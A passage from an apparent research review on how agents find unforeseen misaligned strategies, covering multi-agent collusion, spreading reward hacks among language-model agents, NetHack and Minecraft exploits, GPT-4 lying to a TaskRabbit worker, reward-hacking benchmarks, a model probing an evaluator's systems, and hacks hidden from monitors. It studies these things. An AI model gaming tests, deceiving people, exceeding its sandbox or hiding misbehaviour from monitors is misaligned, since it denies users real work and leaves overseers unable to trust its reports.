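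$$U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P),$$

where $U^{\theta}(\pi^A)$ is the antagonist's score and $U^{\theta}(\pi^P)$ the protagonist's. This difference estimates regret, the gap between how well the protagonist did and how well it could have done. An impossible maze earns the level builder nothing, because both players fail. A maze that only the antagonist can solve earns a lot. The antagonist receives the same reward as the level builder, and the protagonist receives its negative. As the protagonist improves, easy levels stop paying and the level builder has to find harder ones.

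Protagonists trained with PAIRED solved a human-designed labyrinth in 40 percent of trials, compared with 10 percent when the level builder only tried to make the protagonist fail and zero when the training levels were random.

The formula assumes that both players face the same level. In the mazes they do, because the level builder finishes its work before either player starts. But Dharna and colleagues describe an attempt to use PAIRED on a simulated robot, where the level builder could change the resistance of a joint during play. It appeared to tell the players apart, making the task easier for the antagonist and much harder for the protagonist. In effect, its reward became

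$$U^{\theta_A}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta_P}(\pi^P),$$

with different settings for each player. The easiest way to make this difference large is to give one player a trivial task and the other an impossible one. The result no longer measures how much the protagonist has left to learn, and training failed.

The researchers never fully established how the level builder recognised the players. The players may have started to move differently, so that the level builder could recognise them from the robot's current state. The antagonist might even have learned to return to states that the level builder could identify.

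In 2020, Dennis and colleagues reported success on a similar task, in which the level builder applied extra forces to a hopping robot's joints at every step and PAIRED kept the task solvable. The two accounts probably describe different experiments. Together they suggest that letting the level builder act during play makes collusion possible but not inevitable.

The researchers intended the level builder and the antagonist to be allies, and the proof that PAIRED produces a robust protagonist even assumes that the two coordinate perfectly. But the researchers had not wanted the level builder to make the antagonist's task easier. A single agent could not have used this strategy, because it requires one agent to change the task in the other's favor.

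### An arms race that narrows behaviour

Competition does not always increase variety. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) studied an arms race in Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors fight for control of a simulated computer. The warriors share one memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and can overwrite each other's code. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash while it keeps running. Some warriors scatter fatal instructions through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and others search for opponents before attacking.

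The researchers started with one warrior and had a language model write and modify programs until one did well against it. In each later round, the new warrior had to do well against the earlier champions. The score rewards both surviving and eliminating opponents. In a battle between two warriors, two points accrue at a steady rate. The warriors share them equally while both are running, and a sole survivor gets all the remaining points. A warrior that crashes its opponent halfway through therefore gets 1.5 points, and its opponent gets 0.5.

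Kumar and colleagues ran this process from 96 different starting warriors and tested the champions against 317 warriors written by people. Champions from later rounds beat or drew with more of these unfamiliar opponents. Champions from different runs also became more alike in which opponents they did well against, though their code stayed as varied as before.

This makes sense if each new warrior has to cope with a growing list of opponents, because a trick that works on only one of them helps less each round. When warriors had to beat only the latest champion, the runs contained many loops in which $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $c$ beats $a$. Behaviour in such a loop can keep changing without becoming new. Training against up to ten earlier champions reduced the number of loops by 77 percent.

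The trend towards similar behaviour was weak and appeared only across many runs. The measurements compare only results, so two warriors with similar results might still win in different ways. The old champions also stayed fixed, whereas hiders and seekers keep learning.

A simpler experiment in the same paper produced more specialised warriors. The researchers evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, these specialists could beat or draw with 283 of the human-written warriors, but the average specialist could do so against only about 28 percent of them. A collection of narrow specialists may be more useful than one good all-rounder for finding unforeseen strategies.

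### Language models that copy a cheat

Agents built on language models can read one another's work, so a strategy can spread without each agent having to discover it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so no correct program could pass every test. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

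Most of the experiments used one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw those cheats in the record still cheated.

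Vaid suggests that agents may copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance works as a kind of permission, or simply because it shows a method that works. Some evidence supports each explanation. Adding one line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 percent, although the code was the same. But an unlabelled snippet of a working cheat also raised cheating among agents working alone, from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. The agents that cheated in that experiment wrote original code, so they took only the idea from the snippet.

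The effect depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) examined a different kind of hack and found that the older Claude Opus 4.7 often adopted it from a teammate's code, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Agents could see what six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, but no labels showed whether those submissions had passed. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When they posted warnings, the share reached only 12 percent. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated,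 compared with 2 percent of the others.

That last comparison may exaggerate the influence of neighbours. Apart from the planted cheater, agents did not get cheating neighbours at random, and anything that discouraged a whole network from cheating would have affected both agents and their neighbours. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The experiments in which Vaid changed only the shared record are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes agents to cheat.

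#### Where the first cheat came from

Vaid also concludes that cheating emerges spontaneously in teams, because 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty. A follow-up experiment suggests that a sentence in the team instructions caused most of this cheating, rather than the presence of teammates. The sentence said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received it, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty record and did not receive the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

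The cheat was also foreseen, since the instructions explicitly forbade it. These experiments are strong evidence that a known strategy can spread, but they provide little evidence about whether a group will invent a new one.

Hu and colleagues observed a change closer to invention. They passed code along chains of agents, starting with one that had learned to cheat in training. On hard tasks, the cheat often survived after the original agent had left. With one model, the cheat became more common along the chain, and the justifications for it became more frequent and more persuasive. These justifications could improve without any change to the cheat itself. This looks a little like selection, though on the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats.

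### Work that falls between agents

Teams can produce worse results than single agents even if nobody cheats. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching the required 27 would cost at least

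$$\frac{27 \times 4{,}000 + 73 \times 500}{100} = 1{,}445$$

dollars per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose how far to give up each one.

Teams generally gave up more of the safety goal than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. A small gap on this task did not guarantee a small gap on a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17.

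Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete sepsis program, to notice harmful results, and to try to fix them. Controlling for these three behaviours reduced the single agents' estimated advantage from 24 points to 4. The behaviours explained the gap less clearly on the news task.

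The statistical result alone doesn't prove that these behaviours caused the gap. They were labelled from the transcripts by a language model that was shown how each run had turned out, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to quote evidence. The attempted remedies give further support for the causal explanation. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead who could change any part of the program. This brought sepsis teams back to the level of single agents, and news teams close to it for every model except Opus 4.6.

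None of the agents needed a new strategy for this to happen. Each could do its assigned part properly while nobody checked the whole. An evaluator who looks only for agents exploiting a flaw could miss this kind of failure.

### New strategies or more copies

The best evidence that other agents create strategies comes from cases where the strategy needs them. A lone agent could not trap seekers, as the hiders did, or favour an ally, as the level builder did. It could box surf, but would have no reason to. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) also reports that interaction between language models in a simple coordination game can amplify the biases of individual models, override them or introduce new ones. These effects did not increase steadily with group size, and the pattern varied by model.

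Studies of copying give better evidence for spread. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how likely an agent is to adopt one of two opinions, depending on how many others hold it. Across groups of 20 to 500 agents, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size, while the agents' own bias tended to matter less. The agents could only choose between the two given opinions, so the experiment could not have detected a new one.

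Spread still matters for safety, because it can turn one agent's rare discovery into common behaviour, as the message board did in the Hugging Face incident. In Vaid's teams of 256 with an empty record, 2 of 159 agents cheated. If 256 agents each had that chance independently, the probability of at least one cheat would be

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2}{159}\right)^{256} \approx 96\%.$$

A large group may therefore start cheating without a planted cheater. Sharing makes more of $B$ available to each agent's search, $R$, but it may not increase the number of strategies the group finds. It may even reduce that number, since an agent that can copy a working cheat has less reason to look for another.

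To separate the two effects, researchers could give 256 connected agents and 256 isolated ones the same tasks and computing time, then count how many different strategies each group finds. Vaid's experiments are close to this design, but they count how many agents used one kind of cheat the researcher already knew about.

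## What the agent brings: search ability and prior knowledge

In Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads, most gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat pass, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time. Both faced the same kind of task, so the difference came from the agents. This suggests that how rich an environment must be to produce misaligned strategies depends on the agent. Similarly, enlarging the world in Geb stopped adding complexity until the agents could also have more neurons.

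If no behaviour in $B$ both scores higher than the intended one and serves the designers worse, an agent that has mastered the intended behaviour cannot gain from an exploit, however capable it is. But designers can rarely show that no such behaviour exists. They usually learn that an environment contains an exploit when an agent finds it, so they know only about exploits within reach of the agents they have tried.

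### Hallucinating the Oracle

The clearest evidence comes from environments that stayed the same while the agents changed. In NetHack, a 1987 computer game, the player descends through a randomly generated dungeon to fetch an amulet and bring it back to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for it learns nothing. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and reaching new levels. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, a research competition, stayed on the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

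That strategy requires only things an agent encounters in the first few minutes. A much less obvious strategy appeared in the Oracle task, which uses the same game with a different reward. The agent earns 50 points for reaching the Oracle, a character several levels down, and nothing otherwise. No method had made meaningful progress on it without human demonstrations.

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave an agent playing NetHack a second reward based on a language model's knowledge of the game. NetHack displays short messages such as "The door opens." The researchers showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, which did not play the game itself, and asked which one it preferred. They then trained a small network to turn those preferences into a number, which the agent received as the second reward. The reward for a message shrank each time it recurred in the same game.

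The new agent succeeded in about 30 percent of attempts, or 40 percent according to Dharna and colleagues, yet it almost never left the first level. It survived there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a hallucinogenic monster. It killed and ate the mold and began to hallucinate, which in NetHack makes monsters look like other characters. It then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle. The program that awarded points checked only how a nearby character looked, so it counted this as success.

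The last step takes patience. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a hallucinated monster takes on one of 400 equally likely forms each turn. The chance that it has looked like the Oracle at least once after $k$ turns is

$$1 - \left(\frac{399}{400}\right)^k,$$

which reaches one half after about 277 turns. An agent that attacks everything it meets would usually kill the monster, or die, long before that.

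Researchers had been using this environment since 2020, but agents that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the task's reward alone did not find the exploit, probably because they lacked the skills for it. When the task was to maximize the game's score, agents that received only the game's reward hurried down into the dungeon, where stronger monsters threatened them. Agents that received only the language model's reward survived longer and killed more monsters. The hallucination trick was always in $B$, the set of possible behaviours, but an agent had to be good at surviving before its search, $R$, could include it.

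The extra reward also changed what the agent was trying to do, so this is not a pure test of search ability. Each reward alone led to acceptable behaviour, and the exploit appeared only when they were combined. When the instructions to Llama 2 were reworded with nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down and find the real Oracle, although the game and the learning algorithm had not changed. A more capable agent therefore does not necessarily find an exploit, even when it is able to.

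The agent could also solve the task as intended. When Klissarov and colleagues stopped counting successes that occurred during hallucination, their method still performed well, though it succeeded less often. A later paper, *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), mentions the exploit but still uses the Oracle task because it remains hard. By then $L$, the list of expected behaviours, included hallucinating, so an agent that did it would no longer have surprised anyone.

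### Sudden shifts

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt had already studied the effect of capability more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They gave agents flawed rewards in four simulated settings and varied, among other things, the size of the agents' networks and the length of training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward, and in some cases the change was abrupt.

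One setting simulated cars joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks let the car they controlled join the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. This kept the average speed high, because the cars on the motorway far outnumbered the stopped car, but it left that car stuck indefinitely.

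Every network had the same road and reward. A researcher who tested only the smaller networks would have seen sensible driving and had no warning of what a larger one would do. Because these agents learned from scratch, the results show the effect of more capacity or training but not of prior knowledge.

### Tools that do not exist

Prior knowledge can also help an agent avoid an exploit. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT) taught agents to play Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers first recorded a few people's screens and key presses as they played, then used the recordings to train a model that infers key presses from changes on the screen. They used this model to label a huge number of online videos and trained an agent to imitate the players in them. Finally, they improved the agent by reinforcement learning on goals such as obtaining a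 diamond.

If a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item can appear in the inventory even though the player hasn't made it or spent any materials. The player can't use the item, but the reward function mistakenly counted it as obtained. The agent learned to collect rewards this way, then got stuck because making a wooden pickaxe requires a real crafting table.

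A version of the agent that specialised in the first few minutes of human play did not fall into this trap. The researchers suspected that it had a stronger habit of making tables and simple tools properly. A small model shows why this might be enough. Suppose an item earns a reward $r$, and an attempt to fake it succeeds with probability $p_f$. An attempt to make it properly succeeds with probability $p_r$, after which the agent has a chance $q$ of going on to earn later rewards worth $W$. Faking is the better choice if

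$$p_f\, r > p_r\,(r + qW).$$

With $r = 1$, $W = 10$ and $p_f = 0.9$, the right-hand side is 0.45 for a beginner with $p_r = 0.3$ and $q = 0.05$, so faking is the better strategy. For an agent with $p_r = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$, it is 4.8, and making the table properly is far better. The probabilities $p_r$ and $q$ depend on how well the agent plays, so the same Minecraft game can reward faking for one agent and honest work for another.

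In Minecraft, the intended behaviour scores higher in the long run, so only agents that are not yet good enough to benefit from that behaviour settle for the exploit. In CoastRunners, circling scored higher than completing the course, so even a better driver would have had a reason to circle. Greater ability can therefore lead agents to abandon some exploits while making others achievable. Which effect is larger depends on whether the environment's exploits are short cuts to a small reward or the best strategies available.

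### What a language model already knows

The Minecraft agent still had to find the recipe-book trick by pressing buttons. An agent based on a language model starts with knowledge that the environment's designers did not supply, about people, software and institutions. It can therefore find strategies in environments that offer little more than text.

ACES, for example, is a system for producing varied programming puzzles. Dharna and colleagues describe how one language model wrote each puzzle to match a chosen combination of skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. A second model read the code and labelled the skills it required, and the system archived the puzzle under that label. The goal was to fill the archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills.

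In one experiment, the researchers started with only three puzzles. The first model began to add a comment above its code listing many skills the puzzle supposedly required, although the code was simple and had little to do with them. The second model copied these skills into its labels. Most of the archive filled up, so the system appeared to have produced a great variety of hard puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model the code without the comments.

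The first model may not have been trying to deceive anyone. Its instructions were to write a puzzle with certain skills, and the comment may just have repeated them. But the archive rewarded the label, so a false comment worked as well as a good puzzle and was much easier to write.

A search without any knowledge of language would hardly have found this. A program that types letters and spaces at random has 27 choices per character, so it would need about

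$$27^{60} \approx 10^{86}$$

attempts on average to write one particular comment of 60 characters. A language model can write a comment with the same meaning in one attempt. Even if it does so in only one of every 1,000 puzzles, 3,000 puzzles give a 95 percent chance of at least one such comment. The set of possible texts is identical for both searches, but they reach very different parts of it.

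GPT-4 drew on knowledge about people in a similar way during a safety test by the Alignment Research Center. The researchers suggested that it hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. A researcher relayed its messages to the worker. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Dharna and colleagues stress how much help the model had, but it came up with this excuse itself. Nothing in the test environment described eyesight or what a stranger would find believable.

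Knowledge of this kind helps an agent only if something responds to the text it writes. For example, the agent gains nothing from a program comment that the scoring function ignores or a plausible excuse that no person reads. A text environment therefore becomes much richer when its text reaches a person, another language model or a computer's command line, even if the designers add nothing else.

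Some misaligned strategies need almost no environment. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a multiple-choice question and told them that the grader would give the most points for a particular wrong answer. Choosing that answer counted as gaming the task, and this setting had one of the highest average rates of gaming among the eight they tested. The researchers built this opportunity themselves, so the strategy was not unforeseen, but the result shows that models can pursue a score instead of the task even in a very simple environment.

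### Finding an exploit and using it

For a language model, finding an exploit and using it are separate steps. In symbols, if $f$ is the chance that a model finds an exploit and $u$ the chance that it uses one it has found, the measured rate of hacking is

$$h = f \cdot u.$$

Agents that learn from scratch keep whatever raises their reward, so $u$ is close to 1 and they differ mostly in $f$. But a language model can recognise an exploit as unwanted and not use it. The benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure different mixtures of $f$ and $u$, which partly explains why their results differ so much.

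*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) mostly varies $f$. Its models play the word game Wordle on a computer that also holds a file with the solution. At the easiest of six levels the file is in plain view, and at the hardest the researchers encrypt it and bury it in a maze of folders. Hacking became less common as the file became harder to find. Two of the five models, qwen-3.6 and kimi-2.5, read the file in every run at the easiest level and in none at any other. For these two, a slightly better hiding place was enough to make a hackable environment look safe. (A model may also give up on a hidden file because looking for it is more work than playing.)

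*BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. The rate of reward hacking ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, and five of the seven agents were above 50 percent. A prompt that reminded the agents about valid methods lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points. The rate also varied widely by task, with 82.5 percent on one family of tasks and 16.3 percent on another.

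Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found much lower rates in tasks that were closer to ordinary office work. In one task, an agent had to search a large log file for certain records, which takes about eight steps. In one run, OpenAI's o3 noticed a file left over from the grading system that already contained the answers, and copied them in two steps. Thaman classified such behaviour from logs of what each agent read and changed, and recorded separately whether the final answer was correct. The results for seven of the 13 models were:

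| Model | Tasks solved | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but one never used an exploit on the standard tasks and the other did in nearly one case in eight. General ability alone therefore doesn't determine how often a model uses exploits. The environment also matters. When Thaman restricted access to files and checked each step more strictly, the average exploit rate across all models fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks solved barely changed.

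#### When honest work gets harder

All 13 models used exploits more often on the hard tasks, which had more data, less time and additional hidden checks. Successful honest solutions to these tasks took a median of 23 steps instead of 12. Thaman reports that the same exploits were available in both versions. The increases for the two Claude models in the table are too small to be individually significant, but the pattern across all 13 models is significant.

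This resembles the trap in Minecraft. As honest work becomes less likely to succeed, a short cut becomes more attractive, even though the short cut itself has not changed. The comparison is imperfect because the hard versions also contain decoys and stricter rules for the format of answers, which could affect how an agent explores. But other studies have found a similar pattern. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) compared eight models on 20 programming tasks and found that the number of models attempting a hack tended to rise with the difficulty of the task.

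*Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for a cause inside the models. It describes a pattern of activity that indicates a task is going badly and rises during a run before the model hacks. The informative part is the rise within a run, rather than any particular level of the signal. One test used a task that could be solved honestly, but only five of its runs involved hacking, so it provides little evidence about how general the pattern is.

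If this account is right, whether an environment is safe depends on which agent is placed in it. A weaker model may be more likely to try to hack a task that a strong model solves easily, but it may not be able to find the hack. Rates of hacking could therefore be highest for models of intermediate ability, which can find an exploit but can't solve the task without it.

### What training adds

Reinforcement learning seems to increase hacking even in tasks outside the training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further reinforcement learning on reasoning. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. The average increase was 301 percent in programming tasks and 43 percent in the others. The models had practised on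 mathematics and programming problems, so they may have learned tricks there that carried over.

Part of the increase comes from ability. Some of the original models made too little progress on the more complicated tasks to reach the point where they could hack. Training that makes a model more competent raises $f$ in such cases even if it leaves $u$ unchanged. This effect is hard to separate from a change in what the model is willing to do.

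In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits about 23 times as often as DeepSeek-V3. The two models share an architecture and initial training, but developers refined V3 mainly on examples and R1-Zero mainly by reinforcement learning. Thaman treats this as strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with exploit use, but not as proof that it is the cause, because other parts of the later training also differed. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a rise of only 56 percent from V3 to R1, which is related to R1-Zero but was trained differently. Both studies found an increase, but its size depends heavily on the model and the tasks.

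There is more direct evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to write code that handled only the test cases. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that Anthropic attributed some of this behaviour to training that had rewarded it, in the model's system card, a document describing its tests and risks.

Giving a model more time to reason has a weaker effect. All six models in the comparison gamed their tasks more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the behaviour. The two Claude models gamed their tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. The trend may be weak partly because the researchers deliberately chose exploits that require little skill. Extra reasoning could matter more where an exploit is as hard to find as the one in NetHack.

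### Do better models hack less?

There are good reasons to expect the problem to shrink as models improve. A model that understands what people want can recognise an exploit as unwanted, which the CoastRunners agent could not. It can also complete more tasks as intended, so it needs exploits less often. Developers also have a commercial reason to remove behaviour that annoys their customers.

Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were among the most successful models in Thaman's benchmark and used no exploits on standard tasks. *Coding or Cheating?* concludes from tests of Claude Opus 4.8 that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones. That conclusion depends partly on judging that one flagged behaviour, inspecting a computer's build configuration, was an ordinary part of the repair the model had to make. *A model that cheats on low-stakes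 tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

But a model that understands what people want may still act against it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program. Its program looked up the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, instead of doing the calculation, and disabled part of the timing. Asked ten times whether this plan followed the user's intentions, o3 said no every time. In another task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It also hacked in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said that the work would help scientists with real research.

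Hacking was still rare on many tasks. In HCAST, a collection of software tasks, o3 hacked in 0.7 percent of runs. It hacked more than 43 times as often in RE-Bench, which tests AI research, and on one task it eventually did so in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher because o3 could read the whole scoring function in RE-Bench, though the tasks were also harder and the models used different software tools. A low hacking rate on one set of tasks therefore doesn't show that the same model will rarely hack on another.

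Later models have not improved steadily. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The cheating made it almost impossible to measure what the model could do. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure but more than 270 hours if it counts as success, which is beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

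*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model it examined tried to cheat in at least some cybersecurity tests. The cheating rate showed no clear trend with capability, and the institute concludes that training methods have a large influence. A configuration error made one test impossible, and a model taking it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The attempt failed, but the case resembles the Hugging Face incident, where impossible tasks also led agents to look outside the task.

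The evidence doesn't support a general rule that better models hack more, or that they hack less. Better training can lower the share of discovered exploits that a model uses ($u$), while greater ability raises the share of exploits it finds ($f$). Suppose a new model finds 40 percent of the exploits in its tasks, up from 20 percent for the old model, but uses only 10 percent of those it finds, down from 50 percent. Its rate of hacking falls from 10 to 4 percent. Yet the exploits it uses may include some that the old model could not have found and that nobody has prepared for.

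Existing benchmarks would probably miss this change because most of them plant an exploit or look for known types of cheating. Thaman warns that the benchmark's rules may not recognise new kinds of exploit, and AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. Klissarov and colleagues found the Oracle exploit by looking at what a successful agent was doing.

A low rate of detected hacking can also result from better concealment. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it hacking, they discourage hacking but also reward hacks that the monitor cannot detect. METR therefore recommends using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring function and then fixing them, instead of penalising the model. It regards GPT-5.6 Sol's rather open misbehaviour as partly reassuring, because OpenAI detected and reported it. METR thinks a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying,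 unless investigators with access to the company's internal systems can check whether the model has merely learned to avoid detection.

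## Measuring whether a system keeps producing novelty

Counting known hacks cannot show whether agents are still finding new ones. Since the early 1990s, artificial life researchers have worked on the similar problem of telling whether their worlds are still producing anything new. Their metrics measure novelty rather than misalignment, but if the agents in an environment no longer do anything new, no unforeseen misaligned strategies will appear there.

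### Activity statistics and shadow runs

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, start from the idea that useful innovations last. A researcher chooses a component, the unit to count, such as a gene, a genotype or a family of species. Each component $i$ has an activity counter $a_i(t)$ that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists. In this simple version, a component's activity is its age.

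The counters give three statistics. Diversity, $D(t)$, is the number of components present. Mean activity is their average age:

$$\bar{A}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_i a_i(t).$$

New activity includes only components in a narrow band of ages, old enough to have proved useful but young enough to count as new:

$$A_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{i:\ a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t).$$

For example, suppose three components have existed for 100, 20 and 3 steps, and the band runs from 10 to 30. Diversity is 3, mean activity is 41, and new activity is $20/3$, or about 6.7.

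A useless component can also survive for a while by luck. To measure this effect, researchers use a shadow run, a second population with the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths as the real one, but in which individuals are chosen at random to reproduce or die. Components in the shadow run can grow old only by chance. Researchers place the band at the age where a component becomes more likely to belong to the real run than to the shadow run.

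Bedau and colleagues began with three classes of system, and other researchers added more. Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox* (2019), merged them into one list:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Typical activity | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bounded | zero | zero | No adaptive evolution |
| 2 | bounded | zero | unbounded | Old components persist and nothing new appears |
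| 3 | bounded | positive | bounded | New components keep replacing old ones |
| 4a | unbounded | positive | bounded | The number of components keeps growing |
| 4b | bounded | positive | unbounded | Components get older and older |
| 4c | unbounded | positive | unbounded | Both numbers and ages keep growing |

A measure counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew with the square root of time would therefore count as bounded, even though it would increase for ever. In practice, researchers have often judged by eye whether a curve was levelling off. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several curves and using the long-run behaviour of the one that fits best. This is more careful, but it still extrapolates from a finite run.

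Bedau and colleagues compared the fossil record with Echo, a simulated world in which agents fight, trade and mate. They found unbounded activity in the fossil record but not in Echo. However, the components they tracked were genotypes in Echo and families of species in the fossil record. Life on Earth also has no shadow run, so they assumed that any family successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted. The comparison therefore depends partly on these choices.

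### How a trivial system can reach the top class

Suppose a world always contains 50 components. One of them never disappears, and the other 49 keep giving way to new ones, a few of which last long enough to register as new activity. After $t$ steps, mean activity is at least

$$\frac{t}{50},$$

which grows without limit. The permanent component would soon die out by chance in a shadow run, so the comparison with the shadow does not expose the problem. The world belongs in class 4b because of a single component that never changes.

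Geb, the world of agents with evolving neural networks, was the first artificial system to pass the test without continuing human involvement. Its creator, Channon, then looked for faults in the test. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) describes a typical run of 6 million time steps and more than 580 million reproductions, in which mean and new activity stayed well above the shadow's. But after so many random choices, the shadow population had little in common with the real one, so it was no longer a fair baseline. When Channon used the median instead of the mean, so that one old component couldn't determine the result, activity appeared unbounded in the shadow as well.

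The solution was to reset the shadow every 1,000 steps to an exact copy of the real population, and to credit each component only with survival beyond what chance would give:

$$a^N_i(t) = \sum_{\tau \le t} \left(\Delta^R_i(\tau) - \Delta^S_i(\tau)\right).$$

Here $\Delta^R_i$ is 1 if component $i$ exists in the real run and 0 otherwise, and $\Delta^S_i$ is the same for the shadow. A useless component gains and loses equally often, so its total fluctuates around zero. No component in 20 runs fell as low as −30, so Channon took +30 as a sign that a component was useful. By this stricter test, median activity still grew without bound in 15 of the 20 runs. Of the other five populations, three almost died out and two stopped evolving.

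Even median activity can mislead. Dolson and colleagues point out that if selection preserves 51 percent of components unchanged, the median will grow forever, whatever the other components do. Behaviour in Geb is also hard to observe, so a researcher looking for unforeseen strategies there would learn that something useful was persisting, but not what it was.

### The four MODES metrics

Dolson and colleagues doubt that it is productive to classify systems as open-ended or not. Their toolbox, MODES, measures four properties separately so researchers can see how a change to a system affects each one.

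Most mutations are harmful and soon disappear, so the researcher first filters them out. The researcher labels every organism at one moment, and offspring inherit the labels. After a chosen number of generations, only the components of labeled organisms with living descendants count. Without selection, a well-mixed asexual population of $N$ organisms typically takes $2N$ generations to reach the point where all of them descend from a single individual. Selection makes this much faster, so a filter of about $N$ generations often works. Unlike a shadow run, this filter lets through some useless lineages that survived by luck.

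When components are genotypes, a second filter removes parts of the genome that do nothing. The researcher disables one site at a time and keeps those whose loss makes the organism less successful. This misses some interactions. If two sites can each perform the other's function, disabling either one alone has no effect, so both appear useless.

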